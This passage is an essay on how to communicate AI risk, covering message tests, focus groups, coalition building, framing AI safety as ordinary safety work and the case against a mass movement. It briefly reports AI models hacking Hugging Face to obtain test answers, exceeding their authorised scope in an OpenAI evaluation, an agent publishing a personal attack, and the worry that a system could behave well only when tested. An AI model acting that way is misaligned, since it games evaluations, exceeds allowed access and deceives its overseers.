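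The bigger limitation is that MaxDiff scores measure messages only relative to each other. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average around zero. Some messages would score below zero even if each of the 18, shown alone, would persuade a respondent to sign a petition. The result for existential risk shows that people preferred other reasons for acting, but it can't show whether the message put them off, left them unmoved or persuaded them somewhat. The test also didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed, and nobody had to sign or send anything.

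The focus groups gave a further reason for caution about the winning theme. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. An issue can therefore do best in message testing and still prompt few people to write to Congress.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post by a technology founder, describes a British trial that came closer to measuring action and ranked the harms in a different order. Social Change Lab, a group that studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the trial's index, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants later signed a real petition for AI regulation.

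Extinction came last in both studies, so that result is less likely to be an accident of wording. The results are much less consistent on what to say instead. The American study used a MaxDiff test, which ranks only the messages it includes, and environmental harm was not among its six themes. Jobs did fairly poorly in Britain given how many people worry about them. The founder concludes that people act on harms that are specific, local, immediate and possible to fight, such as a data centre that would raise their electricity bills.

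The founder compares a February 2026 protest in London, the largest the campaign group PauseAI had held, with a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. About 300 people came to the protest. More than 1,800 signed the petition, and the project did not go ahead. The comparison is unfair because signing takes far less effort than marching. But the petitioners also had a nearby decision that a few thousand people could change, which the marchers lacked.

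### What people in five countries said they feared

The choice of jobs and children as themes came partly from an earlier survey, Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). In June 2025, the foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. AI as a problem in its own right ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, but 60% of respondents worried about AI replacing human relationships and 57% worried about jobs. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. More people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind (42%) than thought they did (33%).

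Parents worried about chatbots as companions for their children. About half disliked the idea of a friendship with one, and more than two-thirds disliked the idea of a romance. Among students, 60% feared they would struggle to find work. In the focus groups, people talked about respect and being replaceable as well as pay, and the authors think this explains why Americans worried about work when unemployment was only 4.2%.

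Trippenbach and colleagues believe that people see AI as part of a system that already treats them badly. Richer respondents were more optimistic about AI, and other surveys find that richer people also trust institutions more. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that the two attitudes have a common source, which is consistent with the correlation but not proven by it. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that American voters similarly see AI and the cost of living as a single threat from a system they believe is rigged for the elite.

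According to the paper, around 60% of people in various polls do express concern about losing control of AI, about the same as for jobs and relationships. The technology founder cites Seismic for a fall from 67% to 36% in two years, which is hard to reconcile with a steady 60% unless the questions differed. If the 60% figure is right, the difficulty is getting people to prioritise the issue. AI's low ranking may also be out of date, since GZERO Media (2026) reported a poll in 15 countries in which just over a third of respondents named AI development among their top concerns for the next five years.

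The foundation also looked for the people who would be easiest to mobilise. It asked all respondents 15 questions, each with a sliding scale between two opposed statements. The researchers used statistical methods to combine questions that people tended to answer alike, then to sort respondents into 20 groups with similar attitudes. They picked five groups whose members tended to take civic action and either worried about AI or had jobs exposed to it. The paper recommends two of these groups.

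One group is the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", most of whom have mid-level office jobs, often technical ones. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work. The other group, the "World Guardians", contains an estimated 31.2 million people, who tend to be richer, slightly older and socially progressive. They feel fairly safe in their jobs, and they vote, sign petitions and follow the news. Of them, 57% worry about AI making decisions in war, and 60% think there is too little regulation.

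People who vote and sign petitions are good targets for any campaign, so choosing them is little evidence for any particular message. The World Guardians even fit the paper's thesis rather badly, because they are almost twice as likely as others to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations, and they count AI's existential risks among their concerns. A campaigner could reasonably try the extinction argument on them first.

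The organisations behind the research also have a stake in its conclusion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Seismic as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety, and Seismic says its purpose is to use media and data to raise awareness and create urgency. Its staff would probably run the campaigns that the paper recommends. That is a reason to give more weight to the British trial, which another organisation ran.

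### From chatbots to loss of control

A campaign about jobs or children helps to prevent extinction only if it leads to rules that also cover the most dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues describe how this might happen. A teenager's suicide, for example, creates pressure for a law on chatbots, which might require companies to test systems before release, submit to independent audits, accept liability for harm and protect whistleblowers. Once inspectors and procedures exist, a government can use them to look for signs that a system might escape control. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy.

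They admit that the process could stop early if lawmakers require age checks or parental controls and the public then loses interest. Soares had the same doubt about laws against deepfakes.

In a forum post, the founder cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. Molly Russell, a British teenager, died after Instagram's algorithm showed her harmful material. Her father's campaign and a coroner's finding shifted attention from the harmful content to the design of the platforms. The resulting law gave a regulator wide powers over technology companies, and ministers have kept extending it, most recently to AI chatbots. Parliament debated a repeal petition with more than half a million signatures and kept the law. The founder attributes the law's survival to public support for child safety.

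The Act shows that a law prompted by one harm to children can grow to cover other harms to ordinary users. Preventing loss of control requires different expertise, as well as inspectors who can examine a model before anyone uses it. In 2025 California passed laws of both kinds. SB 243 covers companion chatbots, and SB 53 makes leading AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Passing them in the same session doesn't show that one helped the other, because SB 53 addressed catastrophe directly, as the vetoed SB 1047 had done the year before. The founder says it is unproven that work on visible harms leads to rules for the most advanced AI, and calls this the claim "most worth testing".

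The 2026 focus groups come closest to such a test. Engagious recommends starting with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then moving to the Hugging Face incident, then to catastrophe, and ending with specific rules. The rules included government testing, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. In the July round, participants supported six such measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

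This suggests that campaigners may not need to persuade everyone to share their fears, since people can want testing and an emergency switch for other reasons. But both rounds included a warning of catastrophe, so the results can't show what a script about jobs alone would have achieved. The groups were also small, and participants could agree with a measure without giving anything up. Conservatives accepted the specific rules more readily than the general idea of "more regulation", while some liberals expected companies to break the rules.

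### A coalition for AI safety

In *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 article in Transformer, Celia Ford uses the same evidence to give advice about allies. She describes a protest in San Francisco that March against the race to build more powerful AI. It drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, many with signs that outsiders would struggle to understand. She argues that a field used to private meetings between experts, executives and officials has left public anger about AI to industry lobbyists, populist politicians and, at worst, violent individuals. She thinks political organising would give that anger a safer outlet.

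John Sherman, a former television producer who runs a non-profit about extinction risk, says that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination." He imagines a family in Ohio. The father worries about AI at work, a data centre is going up behind the school, a teenager spends hours with ChatGPT, and a daughter at college wants to leave and work in construction. Sherman would start with the worry each of them already has. Alex McCoy, who organises left-wing support at the advocacy group Humans First, gives a more political reason. He says advocates of AI safety will never match the industry's money, so they need allies with power of their own. He describes jobs, surveillance and data centres as symptoms, and an unaccountable group of billionaires with too much power as the disease.

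In a comment on Transformer, one reader disputes that diagnosis, arguing that loss of control is a different problem from unemployment or concentrated wealth. The objection is partly right. A publicly owned laboratory with generous employment terms could still build a system with the wrong goals. Stricter oversight of companies might help with both problems, but redistributing their profits would help only with unemployment and concentrated wealth.

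The commentator Anton Leicht, whom Ford interviewed, fears that a popular movement would drop the issue of extinction altogether. The demands that draw crowds, such as bans on new data centres, may make poor policy, and pursuing them could damage the field's reputation for expertise. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and will listen to whoever turns up. Ford adds that existential risk is already at the bottom of the public's list of concerns, so advocates have little to lose. She cites Seismic for this, so her article does not independently support the paper.

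Another reader worried that a coalition built around left-wing causes would make AI safety a partisan issue and have no influence on a Republican administration. This seems avoidable, since the same sequence of arguments worked with both conservative and liberal groups in the Engagious results. Conservatives did worry more about China, and some conservative men wanted a binding international agreement so that the United States would not be the only country held back by rules.

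Sherman's career shows the danger of a populist tone. The Center for AI Safety hired him to run its public engagement, but parted ways with him about two weeks later, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably demand a shutdown.

### The charge of bait and switch

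A speaker who talks about jobs to win support for preventing extinction may be misleading the audience. Critics call this a bait and switch. The personal website fromjason.xyz makes a similar complaint about *We've Lost Control of AI*, a video by the science presenter Hank Green. Green read out the CAIS statement almost word for word but left out "extinction". The video's description also omitted the word, but sent viewers to a ControlAI page that uses it in the opening sentence. Green did warn of catastrophe, so his viewers have less reason to feel tricked than someone who signs up to protect office jobs and then discovers a campaign against superintelligence.

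Advocates have a good reply to the charge of deception when they would want to solve the visible problem anyway. The founder says that safer products for children and a say for communities over local data centres would be worth winning even if they never led to rules for the most advanced AI. A parent who joins a campaign for safer chatbots and gets them has not been deceived. A commenter on the post thinks the arguments for extinction risk are wrong and would never join a movement devoted to it, but he would join one about the harms he can see. Someone like him can be a useful ally while fully aware of what the others believe.

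Being open about catastrophic risk also seems to have few drawbacks. The Engagious script moves from jobs to catastrophe in one sitting, so listeners hear about both before anyone asks for their support. Talk of extinction also doesn't seem to distract people from AI's other harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this worry on 10,800 people and stated the result in their paper's title, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

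The reply is weaker when speakers exaggerate the visible harm or don't really believe in it. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories such as Adam Raine's partly because of the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example. They acknowledge that this leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be, but still recommend the stories "regardless of how common they may be". Including a figure for how often such deaths happen would help to correct the false impression that even a true story can leave.

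Advocates may also be tempted to campaign on environmental harm, since it did best in the British trial. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, published by the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that people greatly overestimate the damage from data centres, and that some businesses blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. The company benefits from enthusiasm for AI, but a safety advocate who privately agrees with it about data centres shouldn't campaign against them on environmental grounds. Fear for jobs is already widespread, so advocates hardly need to encourage it. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

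Even an open alliance can end when one side gets what it wanted. After several lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers, Character.AI, the largest provider of companion chatbots, barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations. A parent who had campaigned for exactly that restriction could reasonably stop there, while someone who had joined the same campaign out of fear of superintelligence would still have nearly all of their work ahead.

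## The case for presenting AI safety as ordinary safety work

Worried parents and opponents of superintelligence stop agreeing because unsafe chatbots and loss of control are different problems. A speaker can avoid this split by opening with a present-day failure that has the same cause as the feared catastrophe. AI safety then sounds like aviation safety or drug safety, where people study a powerful technology's failures to prevent worse ones. Audiences can support that work without adopting a philosophy or thinking of the researchers as a movement, just as passengers support aircraft inspections.

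A computing student who ran the effective altruism club at the Rochester Institute of Technology tried presenting AI safety as ordinary safety work after hearing people give it as their main example of what was weird about effective altruism. The club advertised a discussion with a poster headed "A.I. Safety" and the line "A.I. could exceed human intelligence within decades. Will it be used for good?" Two new people joined, far more than usual, though the student acknowledged that a technical university was a receptive place to try it. The pitch behind the poster was that AI is growing more powerful, makes many mistakes and is spreading, so someone has to make sure it doesn't accidentally do terrible things. That problem, of which extinction is the extreme case, is worth solving even if AI never threatens humanity.

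### Building up from real systems

Aryeh Englander, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a fuller version in *On presenting the case for AI risk* (2022). He mostly talks to engineers who work on military, space and public health systems, and he starts with problems in the AI they already have. Systems meet an objective as written but not as intended. They cause side effects, fail in unfamiliar conditions and are vulnerable to deliberate attacks. Engineers struggle to test them or explain their behavior, and competition tempts everyone to skip precautions. He adds only at the end that the same problems could be catastrophic in much more powerful systems.

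Englander recalls almost no resistance, even to the last part, and many listeners reach that conclusion before he states it. He sometimes then offers reasons not to worry, such as the idea that nobody would be stupid enough to deploy a dangerous system without safeguards, but the engineers usually reject these themselves. He met resistance only when he led with long-term concerns, or when listeners recognised the argument and dismissed it because of its source, either because they weren't utilitarians or because they had heard about Yudkowsky and thought it was all science fiction. A commenter described the difference as building up from real-world details instead of building down from an AI apocalypse.

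Englander offers three explanations. First, he avoids topics on which people have a ready-made answer. Second, he is mainly asking for more safety work on today's AI, which is easier to accept than a claim about extinction. Third, his listeners know that nobody will deploy their systems unless those systems are extremely reliable, so safety already helps them get what they want. He thinks researchers at a commercial start-up might be much harder to convince.

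All this is the recollection of one speaker, Englander, who calls it anecdotal, and his listeners could agree without committing to anything. A commenter who used a similar approach found that most people agreed but none changed what they did unless they were already effective altruists. Englander replied that he had seen people become more interested in joining or promoting safety projects.

The Rochester student's later post, *My proven AI safety explanation as a computing student*, reports no failures, but its successes include a visitor to a club fair who accepted the explanation without enthusiasm and a classmate whose "hmm" the student took as reluctant agreement. Another classmate thought the danger was a long way off, and the student agreed. These conversations suggest that a modest opening avoids arguments, but they are much weaker evidence that it persuades anyone.

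### The choices a speaker makes

An opening example should give the speaker and the listener something to agree on. The student uses a robot vacuum cleaner that someone had trained not to bump into walls. It learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors on its back. Speakers in 2026 have more serious examples, but some don't suit this purpose. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an AI that also deleted a year of lecture notes, which the professor later recovered. The story is easy to picture, but it makes the AI sound like a clumsy assistant and gives no reason to expect worse. Schneier (2026), *Malicious AI*, describes a more sinister case, in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a man who had rejected its code. A commenter there objected that nobody could know the agent had acted alone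 without seeing its instructions. A published test result is a safer example because the speaker can say who measured what.

The order of claims determines what the listener is considering at each point. One commenter admired the student's pitch because it starts with evidence, explains how the evidence leads to the claim, then states the claim and answers an obvious objection. Most people state the claim first and rush the explanation. The student explains that a very intelligent system could understand what people want and still do what its programming rewards, which also answers the common objection that a clever machine would know what we meant.

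Plain words keep listeners from feeling shut out. ADEPT's *An introduction to talking climate* (2026), a guide from a British association of council directors, warns that technical and elite jargon alienates people, and that they distrust statistics. In AI safety, terms like "x-risk" or "alignment" can also identify the speaker as a member of the group that Englander's few hostile listeners had already dismissed. Transformer cites a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, whose main complaints about their own community were overly theoretical arguments and insularity.

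When a speaker admits uncertainty, listeners have less reason to raise the doubts themselves. A commenter on Englander's post mentions the blogger Dynomight, who got hostile reactions to an article on humidifiers and air quality. The hostility disappeared after he added some friendly caveats, though he kept nearly all of the content. But caveats can also make a claim too vague to be informative. "AI may pose risks" is compatible with almost any belief. An estimate such as "a 10% chance" is more informative and still admits uncertainty.

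Analogies for AI serve different purposes. Comparing AI to aircraft or medicines makes regulation sound normal. The student compares humans facing a superintelligence to chimpanzees facing humans, which explains why people might be unable to outwit it. The CAIS statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war conveys the scale of the risk. A speaker who uses only the aircraft comparison explains why someone should inspect AI, but not how bad a failure could be.

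A speaker's credentials help listeners who can't judge the technical argument, so the speaker has to be someone they already have reason to trust. Geoffrey Hinton's standing as a computer scientist doesn't depend on effective altruism. Company leaders know the technology, but their warnings left conservatives in the Engagious groups unconvinced.

A request for action gives worried people something to do. One conference presentation lacked such a request, and a commenter on *Poster Session on AI Safety* wrote that a section on what to do would relieve the "unresolved tension". Englander's request is easy for engineers, since making systems reliable is already their job. A request also has to offer people something. In *AI safety groups should imitate career development clubs*, the former head of marketing for Columbia University's effective altruism group criticises one of the group's posters,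 which invited students to scan a link and talk about AI. Students applied, but not the talented machine-learning students the group wanted. The Rochester poster also offered a conversation, so it may have had the same limitation.

A
 poorly chosen messenger can undermine a well-designed message. John Sherman, who wants campaigners to start with a family's everyday worries, also told Transformer that the movement needs "an army of surrogates who are regular people" speaking in their own communities. Akshyae Singh, who says he can explain the dangers to his own parents, set up an eight-week fellowship for people who make videos for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. The student says that, at a minimum, racists and sex offenders should do no public outreach on AI safety because they would discredit it.

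### Copying Climate Outreach

A regular person in one community can be an outsider in another, so speakers need to know their audience. Climate campaigners faced this problem earlier. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, they made a global danger easier to grasp by connecting it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. The British charity Climate Outreach studied which messages suited which audiences.

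According to Climate Outreach's *What is Britain Talks Climate?*, the project began in 2020, when the charity and its partners surveyed 10,385 British adults, held 12 focus groups and conducted 35 long interviews. They used a model from the research group More in Common that sorts people into seven segments by their values, not their age or income. Each respondent's segment depends on their answers to 16 "golden questions" about values and beliefs, according to SOS-UK's *Students Talk Climate*, which reused the questions on 1,655 students.

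Views on climate differ more between segments than between age groups. In the 2025 edition, which drew on more than 7,000 people, 64% of the public worried about climate change, but only 37% of Traditional Conservatives and 46% of Dissenting Disruptors did. The advice for each segment also differs, as Peet (2025) explains in *Your Britain Talks Climate & Nature questions answered*. The Incrementalist Left, 21% of the population, care about many environmental issues, so speakers should celebrate what communities are already doing. Dissenting Disruptors, 20% of the population, doubt that leaders take ordinary people into account, so the charity recommends giving a voice to people in affected communities. In *Talking about... climate change and nature* (2025), it also advises communicators to show the range of people involved, not just the extremes.

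Support for a council's net zero targets rose from 50% to 64% when the question mentioned concrete benefits of the kind Peet lists, such as cleaner air and warmer homes. Some of the additional supporters may only have wanted warmer homes, which is fine if the campaign delivers them. AI safety has fewer benefits of this kind to offer, because most of its benefits come from preventing disasters.

Ben Matthews, who co-founded a marketing agency for non-profits, wants to build an equivalent for AI. In *Common Signals*, a fundraising page on Manifund, he proposes to survey about 2,000 American adults, sort them by values, and test which messages change each group's understanding and which speakers each group trusts. The results would be free for everyone to use, including people who care only about AI's present harms. He asked for $58,000, or $12,000 for a smaller version, and had no pledges when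 he posted the page. Matthews says he is not an AI safety insider and would hire a specialist for the analysis. He would publish the results even if the groups don't differ.

That finding is possible because people have had decades to connect climate change to their politics and values, and may not yet have done so with AI. Until someone runs the test, a speaker can use the method but has to guess at the details. For example, Dissenting Disruptors might listen more to an office worker whose employer has installed AI agents than to a professor.

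### A worked example

The paragraph below is an invented illustration of how an effective altruist might explain AI risk to another.

> From a longtermist perspective, existential risk from misaligned AGI is plausibly the most pressing problem to work on. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 10%. With trillions of future lives at stake, even a tiny reduction in that risk has enormous expected value. The problem gets too little attention and more work could reduce the risk, so talented people should consider a career in AI alignment.

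Longtermism, the trillions of future lives, expected value and neglectedness are reasons to prioritize AI safety over malaria. Without them, the case for AI safety is a claim about the world.

> Misaligned AGI could cause an existential catastrophe. Toby Ord puts the chance at 10% this century.

These terms need translating for a general audience. "Misaligned AGI" becomes AI that matches or exceeds human abilities and has goals nobody intended. "Existential catastrophe" is harder to translate because "disaster" would be too weak and "extinction" would be too narrow, as Ord's estimate also covers outcomes that some people survive.

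AI that matches or exceeds human abilities and has goals nobody intended could kill everyone, or do damage that humanity never recovers from. Toby Ord puts the chance at 10% this century.

A stranger can understand this but has no reason to believe it, so some evidence should come first. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to an internal test, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). OpenAI then built an evaluation to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards of the released product went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases.

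The opening should quote the zero along with the 48%. The 48% alone would be more alarming, but a reader who looked it up and found that the zero had been left out would distrust everything else. The phrase about safeguards has to stay for the same reason. The wording should also describe what the model did without saying that it "wanted" to escape, so that readers don't get stuck on whether machines want things.

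One test is weak evidence about catastrophe, so outreach that describes a test also has to explain how the two are connected. The explanation is that developers still have no reliable way to get the behaviour they intend, and they are trying to build far more capable systems.

Replacing Ord with Hinton would give the estimate a better-known name. But the 10% that Hinton called reasonable was for the next 20 years, so changing the name would change the claim. The rewritten version keeps Ord and adds that other experts disagree. (Ord also co-founded effective altruism, which a speaker should be ready to say if anyone asks.)

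Most readers can't devote their careers to AI safety, so outreach asks them to support independent checks instead. These checks should start before a product is released, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test.

> In 2026 OpenAI tested how its AI models handle very hard or impossible tasks. One model, running without the public product's safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while a newer model never did. Developers can fix some failures, but they still can't reliably make AI behave as they intend. They are also trying to build systems that match or exceed human abilities. If such a system had goals nobody intended, it could kill everyone or cause damage humanity never recovers from. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of a catastrophe on that scale at 10% this century, though other experts think it is much lower. The most powerful AI systems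 should have to pass independent checks, as aircraft and medicines do, starting while companies are still building them.

Comparing the two versions claim by claim shows what has changed.

| Original claim | Rewritten version |
|---|---|
| AI with unintended goals could cause an existential catastrophe | Kept, in plain words |
| Ord puts the chance at 10% this century | Kept, with the disagreement added |
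| Future lives make a tiny reduction in risk enormously valuable | Removed, because it rests on a moral premise |
| Few people work on the problem, and more work would help | Removed, because it matters mainly to someone choosing a career or a donation |

The new version keeps the factual claim about the danger. A smoother version, such as "Powerful AI can cause serious harm, so companies should test it properly," would have lost it, because a reader could agree with that sentence while thinking only of harms like deleted lecture notes. A speaker can check that the claim is still there by asking someone who has seen only the new version what the worst outcome is and how likely it is.

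### What a moderate tone can hide

That smoother sentence illustrates the main objection to this approach, which is that people hear an ordinary tone and assume an ordinary risk. The Rochester poster is open to the same criticism, because "Will it be used for good?" suggests a discussion about how people use AI, with no hint that they might lose control of it. The poster's designer expected some people who fear extinction to object to newcomers who took the danger less seriously.

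A commenter on Englander's post worried that an organisation persuaded by the modest case might set up a team to study algorithmic bias, gain a false sense of security, and feel entitled to take more risks elsewhere. The commenter thought such a team would be better than none, but a loss if it replaced one that would have studied how AI systems work internally.

Aviation also became safe partly because investigators could study each crash and apply the lessons to the next aircraft. Another commenter asked why, if early failures are normal in a young field, engineers wouldn't fix them long before they killed everyone. The OpenAI result makes this question harder to answer, because the failure rate fell from 48% to zero in a newer model. However, OpenAI designed that test after the failure had happened in the real world. The fear about superintelligence is that the first serious failure could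 leave nobody able to learn from it, perhaps because a system with the wrong goals had behaved well in every test. Aircraft don't behave differently when they are inspected, so a speaker has to argue for this part separately, and the commenter thought that meant talking about misaligned goals after all.

Englander builds up to his argument in stages. He first raises the objection to it himself, and many listeners answer it for him. If they don't, he answers it, having already shown that he knows about real systems and takes the opposing case seriously. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* predicts a similar progression among the public. A parent who starts with AI companions may learn why nobody can make these systems completely safe for children, then begin to see what that weakness means in other uses.

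This works best when the audience stays to the end, as people usually do at a talk. It works less well when a campaign spreads the stages over several posts, because some readers drop out after each one. Anything long enough to make an argument should therefore include the severe claim, which takes one sentence in the rewritten paragraph. If a poster has no room for the claim, the event it advertises can still include it.

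The ordinary tone also favours ordinary remedies. Someone who has heard about inspections and standards will be ready to support more of them, but not the worldwide halt that MIRI wants. Drug regulation comes closer to a halt than aviation inspections, because a company can't sell a new medicine until it has shown that the benefits outweigh the risks, and no developer could currently show this for a superintelligence. But that rule governs sales, and an unapproved medicine is little danger to the public while it stays in a laboratory, whereas OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems from inside a test. Anyone who wants companies to stop building superintelligence, not just selling it, has to explain why building it could be dangerous in itself.

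## The case for speaking to a smaller, committed audience

Some outreach is meant for people who are thinking of changing careers, and the reasons that the rewritten paragraph left out matter to them. Movement-based messaging presents reducing AI risk as one way to do the most good, and invites the audience into effective altruism. It will lose most listeners, but its defenders think the few who stay can do more about the problem than a large audience that mildly agrees.

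Arden Koehler directs the web programme at 80,000 Hours, which now concentrates on helping people make the arrival of very capable AI go well. In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, Koehler (2025) argues that her team should keep teaching effective altruism's ideas and sending readers to its community, rather than drop the movement as a distraction. The memo gives her own view, but that view helps shape the team's strategy.

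### Why premises matter for careers

As the Microsoft organiser conceded, fear for one's own family is a weak reason to change jobs. Someone who cares about strangers as much as about themselves has a much stronger reason. A talk that opens with impartiality and scale will therefore tend to hold the attention of people who might change careers and bore the rest.

Joining the movement can also be evidence of a person's motives. A commenter on the memo thinks that someone who spent years in effective altruism, and changed causes along the way, is less likely to have come to AI for status or power. Such evidence is more useful now that safety work can pay well. William MacAskill writes in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that technical safety researchers at some employers start at around $1 million a year, including equity. Public campaigners earn much less and attract more hatred.

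Koehler emphasizes how people think after they join. She compares the effort to make AI go well to a start-up testing products rather than a factory making them, because nobody has a reliable method that more money and staff could scale up. Plans will have to change, perhaps quickly. For example, the worry that a small group could use AI to seize power has become prominent only recently. Recruits who have learned that a certain rule is good, but not why, may not notice when it stops helping and may keep lobbying for it.

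Koehler also expects moral questions that common sense hasn't had to answer, such as whether AI systems should have rights, or whether it would be good for the United States to win the race to build the most powerful AI. People will face these questions in a field full of money, hype and political ambition. A community that talks openly about right and wrong can reward members for resisting those temptations. Koehler admits that effective altruists give in to them too, and that the movement produced Bankman-Fried. But she thinks the alternatives are less suited to the task, because professional AI safety researchers tend to avoid explicit moral argument and a new movement would take too long to build.

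Other readers of the memo disagreed about how this works. One thought that teaching the concepts achieves little in itself, and that outreach instead finds people who already think this way and connects them so they learn quickly from each other. Another thought outreach often strengthens a half-formed inclination. If most of the benefit comes from finding people, a good question on a poster might achieve as much as a long course. If it comes from teaching, an AI safety group could teach the same habits to people who came because of a talk about chatbots. Koehler also calls adding these qualities to the AI safety community a reasonable strategy, which makes her case for the ideas stronger than her case for the movement.

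### Do these recruits do better work?

Most of the evidence comes from inside the effective altruism movement. In 2023 Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, helped to survey AI safety experts. Of the 54 experts asked, 19 replied. A majority of respondents thought that engaging with effective altruism generally improves a person's safety work, through clearer reasoning, sensible priorities and a willingness to take risks seriously. Respondents also mentioned harms, including that the movement can seem cultish and tends to steer promising researchers towards abstract problems. The organisers warned that they were less likely to know experts who think the movement makes people's work worse.

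A majority of the same experts wanted most organisations with an effective altruism brand to drop the brand if they hoped to contribute to AI safety. The two answers are compatible if effective altruism's ideas help the people who absorb them but its name puts off everyone else.

MacAskill relays the stronger claim that people with an effective altruist mindset achieve far more in AI safety than others do. He writes that many of the best examples are too sensitive to publish, and instead quotes a list of prominent people whose values seem close to the movement's. The list includes Neel Nanda, despite his doubts about longtermism.

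A commenter on Koehler's memo pointed out that the claim may be circular. If the movement decides which institutes do the most valuable work and then steers its members towards them, those institutes will be full of its members. Another commenter complained that the movement has become a talent programme for Anthropic. A third replied that, in their experience, effective altruists made up under a quarter of trust and safety teams at the leading companies but over 80% of the people on the least glamorous safety projects. That is one person's impression, and no study seems to have followed recruits from both kinds of outreach and compared what they do several years later.

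The two kinds of outreach differ in more than tone.

| | Movement-based messaging | General messaging |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Students and professionals who might change careers | Voters, parents, workers and the officials who answer to them |
| Premises required | Strangers matter as much as oneself, and scale and neglect should guide the choice of work | AI could seriously harm people alive today |
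| Action sought | A new career, a large donation, joining the community | Support for rules, a letter to a legislator, a vote |
| Measure of success | How many people move into useful work, and how well they do it | Changes in belief and salience, then letters, votes and laws |
| Typical failure | Capable people leave because of the philosophy, and those who stay think alike | Many people agree and do nothing, or back a rule that misses the danger |

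Campaigns and careers organisations need different measures of success, and a speaker who applies the wrong one will misjudge the result. Twelve people at a discussion group is a poor result for a campaign, but a very good one for a careers organisation if two of them spend their careers on AI safety.

### Leicht's argument against a mass movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Anton Leicht also argues that AI safety advocates should avoid the mass audience. Leicht argues that people join a movement because of a broad idea and a few specific demands, and that they often see a change of demand as a betrayal. But useful AI rules go out of date, so a movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed limit on the computing power used in training, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025.

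Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. A fall in the risk of extinction can't be observed, so AI safety leaders can't prove that a new strategy is better, and members drift towards issues they can see, such as the behaviour of technology companies, inequality or the environment. Leicht expects organisers to lose control of the message in this way.

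Leicht contrasts this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind a single demand. MIRI also has a single demand, a worldwide halt. It is easy to explain and doesn't depend on the details of how companies train their models, so Leicht's point about shifting demands hardly applies to it. He objects to the policy itself, because he thinks a popular movement for a pause is doomed to fail and that progress will come from quiet negotiation. Much of the dispute over movements is about whether the right policy is simple.

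Leicht also fears that an organised movement would look artificial. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws after populists such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn opposed it. Leicht thinks the opposition succeeded because the senators believed the anger was spontaneous. A politician who hears from 5,000 campaigners assumes that many more voters feel the same. If a funder recruited the 5,000, they may represent only themselves, and opponents can use them to dismiss the genuine anger too. The danger is plausible, but politicians can also see broad support for regulation in opinion polls, which don't depend on who organises the protests.

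Experts could suffer as well. Research on environmental protest suggests that radical groups can help moderate ones, as long as the public sees them as clearly distinct. In AI safety, radical and moderate groups may share funders, so a protester's worst slogan could count against a researcher advising a legislator. This is a problem for defenders of movement-based messaging, because recruiting a whole field through one community helped create those ties.

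Leicht prefers groups that speak for a particular constituency on a particular issue, and doesn't propose recruiting more effective altruists. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual abuse images of children. Artists could do the same for copyright, and workers for jobs. In practice this is close to the strategy of starting with visible harms, but with many small campaigns instead of a coalition that calls itself AI safety.

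### When the crowd arrives

Events in spring 2026 partly tested Leicht's prediction. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released a bill to ban new data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity prices. According to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, the bill never defined "safe" and had no route to an international treaty. Sanders spoke at length about extinction when he announced the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for deepfakes, immigration enforcement and electricity costs. The article calls people worried about catastrophe a very junior partner in the coalition against AI.

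That looks like the start of the loss of control Leicht described. But one of the country's best-known politicians was warning the public about extinction weeks after meeting Yudkowsky and Soares in Berkeley.

In *Seductive Salience* (2026), Leicht grants that this resembles success but argues that once an issue becomes prominent, the resulting laws depend more on the national mood than on whether they would work. Public anger is good at stopping a law, as it stopped the ban on state rules, because opponents don't have to agree on anything else. Some policies, such as large-scale redistribution, can't pass without it. But he thinks frontier safety rules need precision, because a clumsy rule could lead companies to keep their most powerful systems for internal use, where the public has less influence over them.

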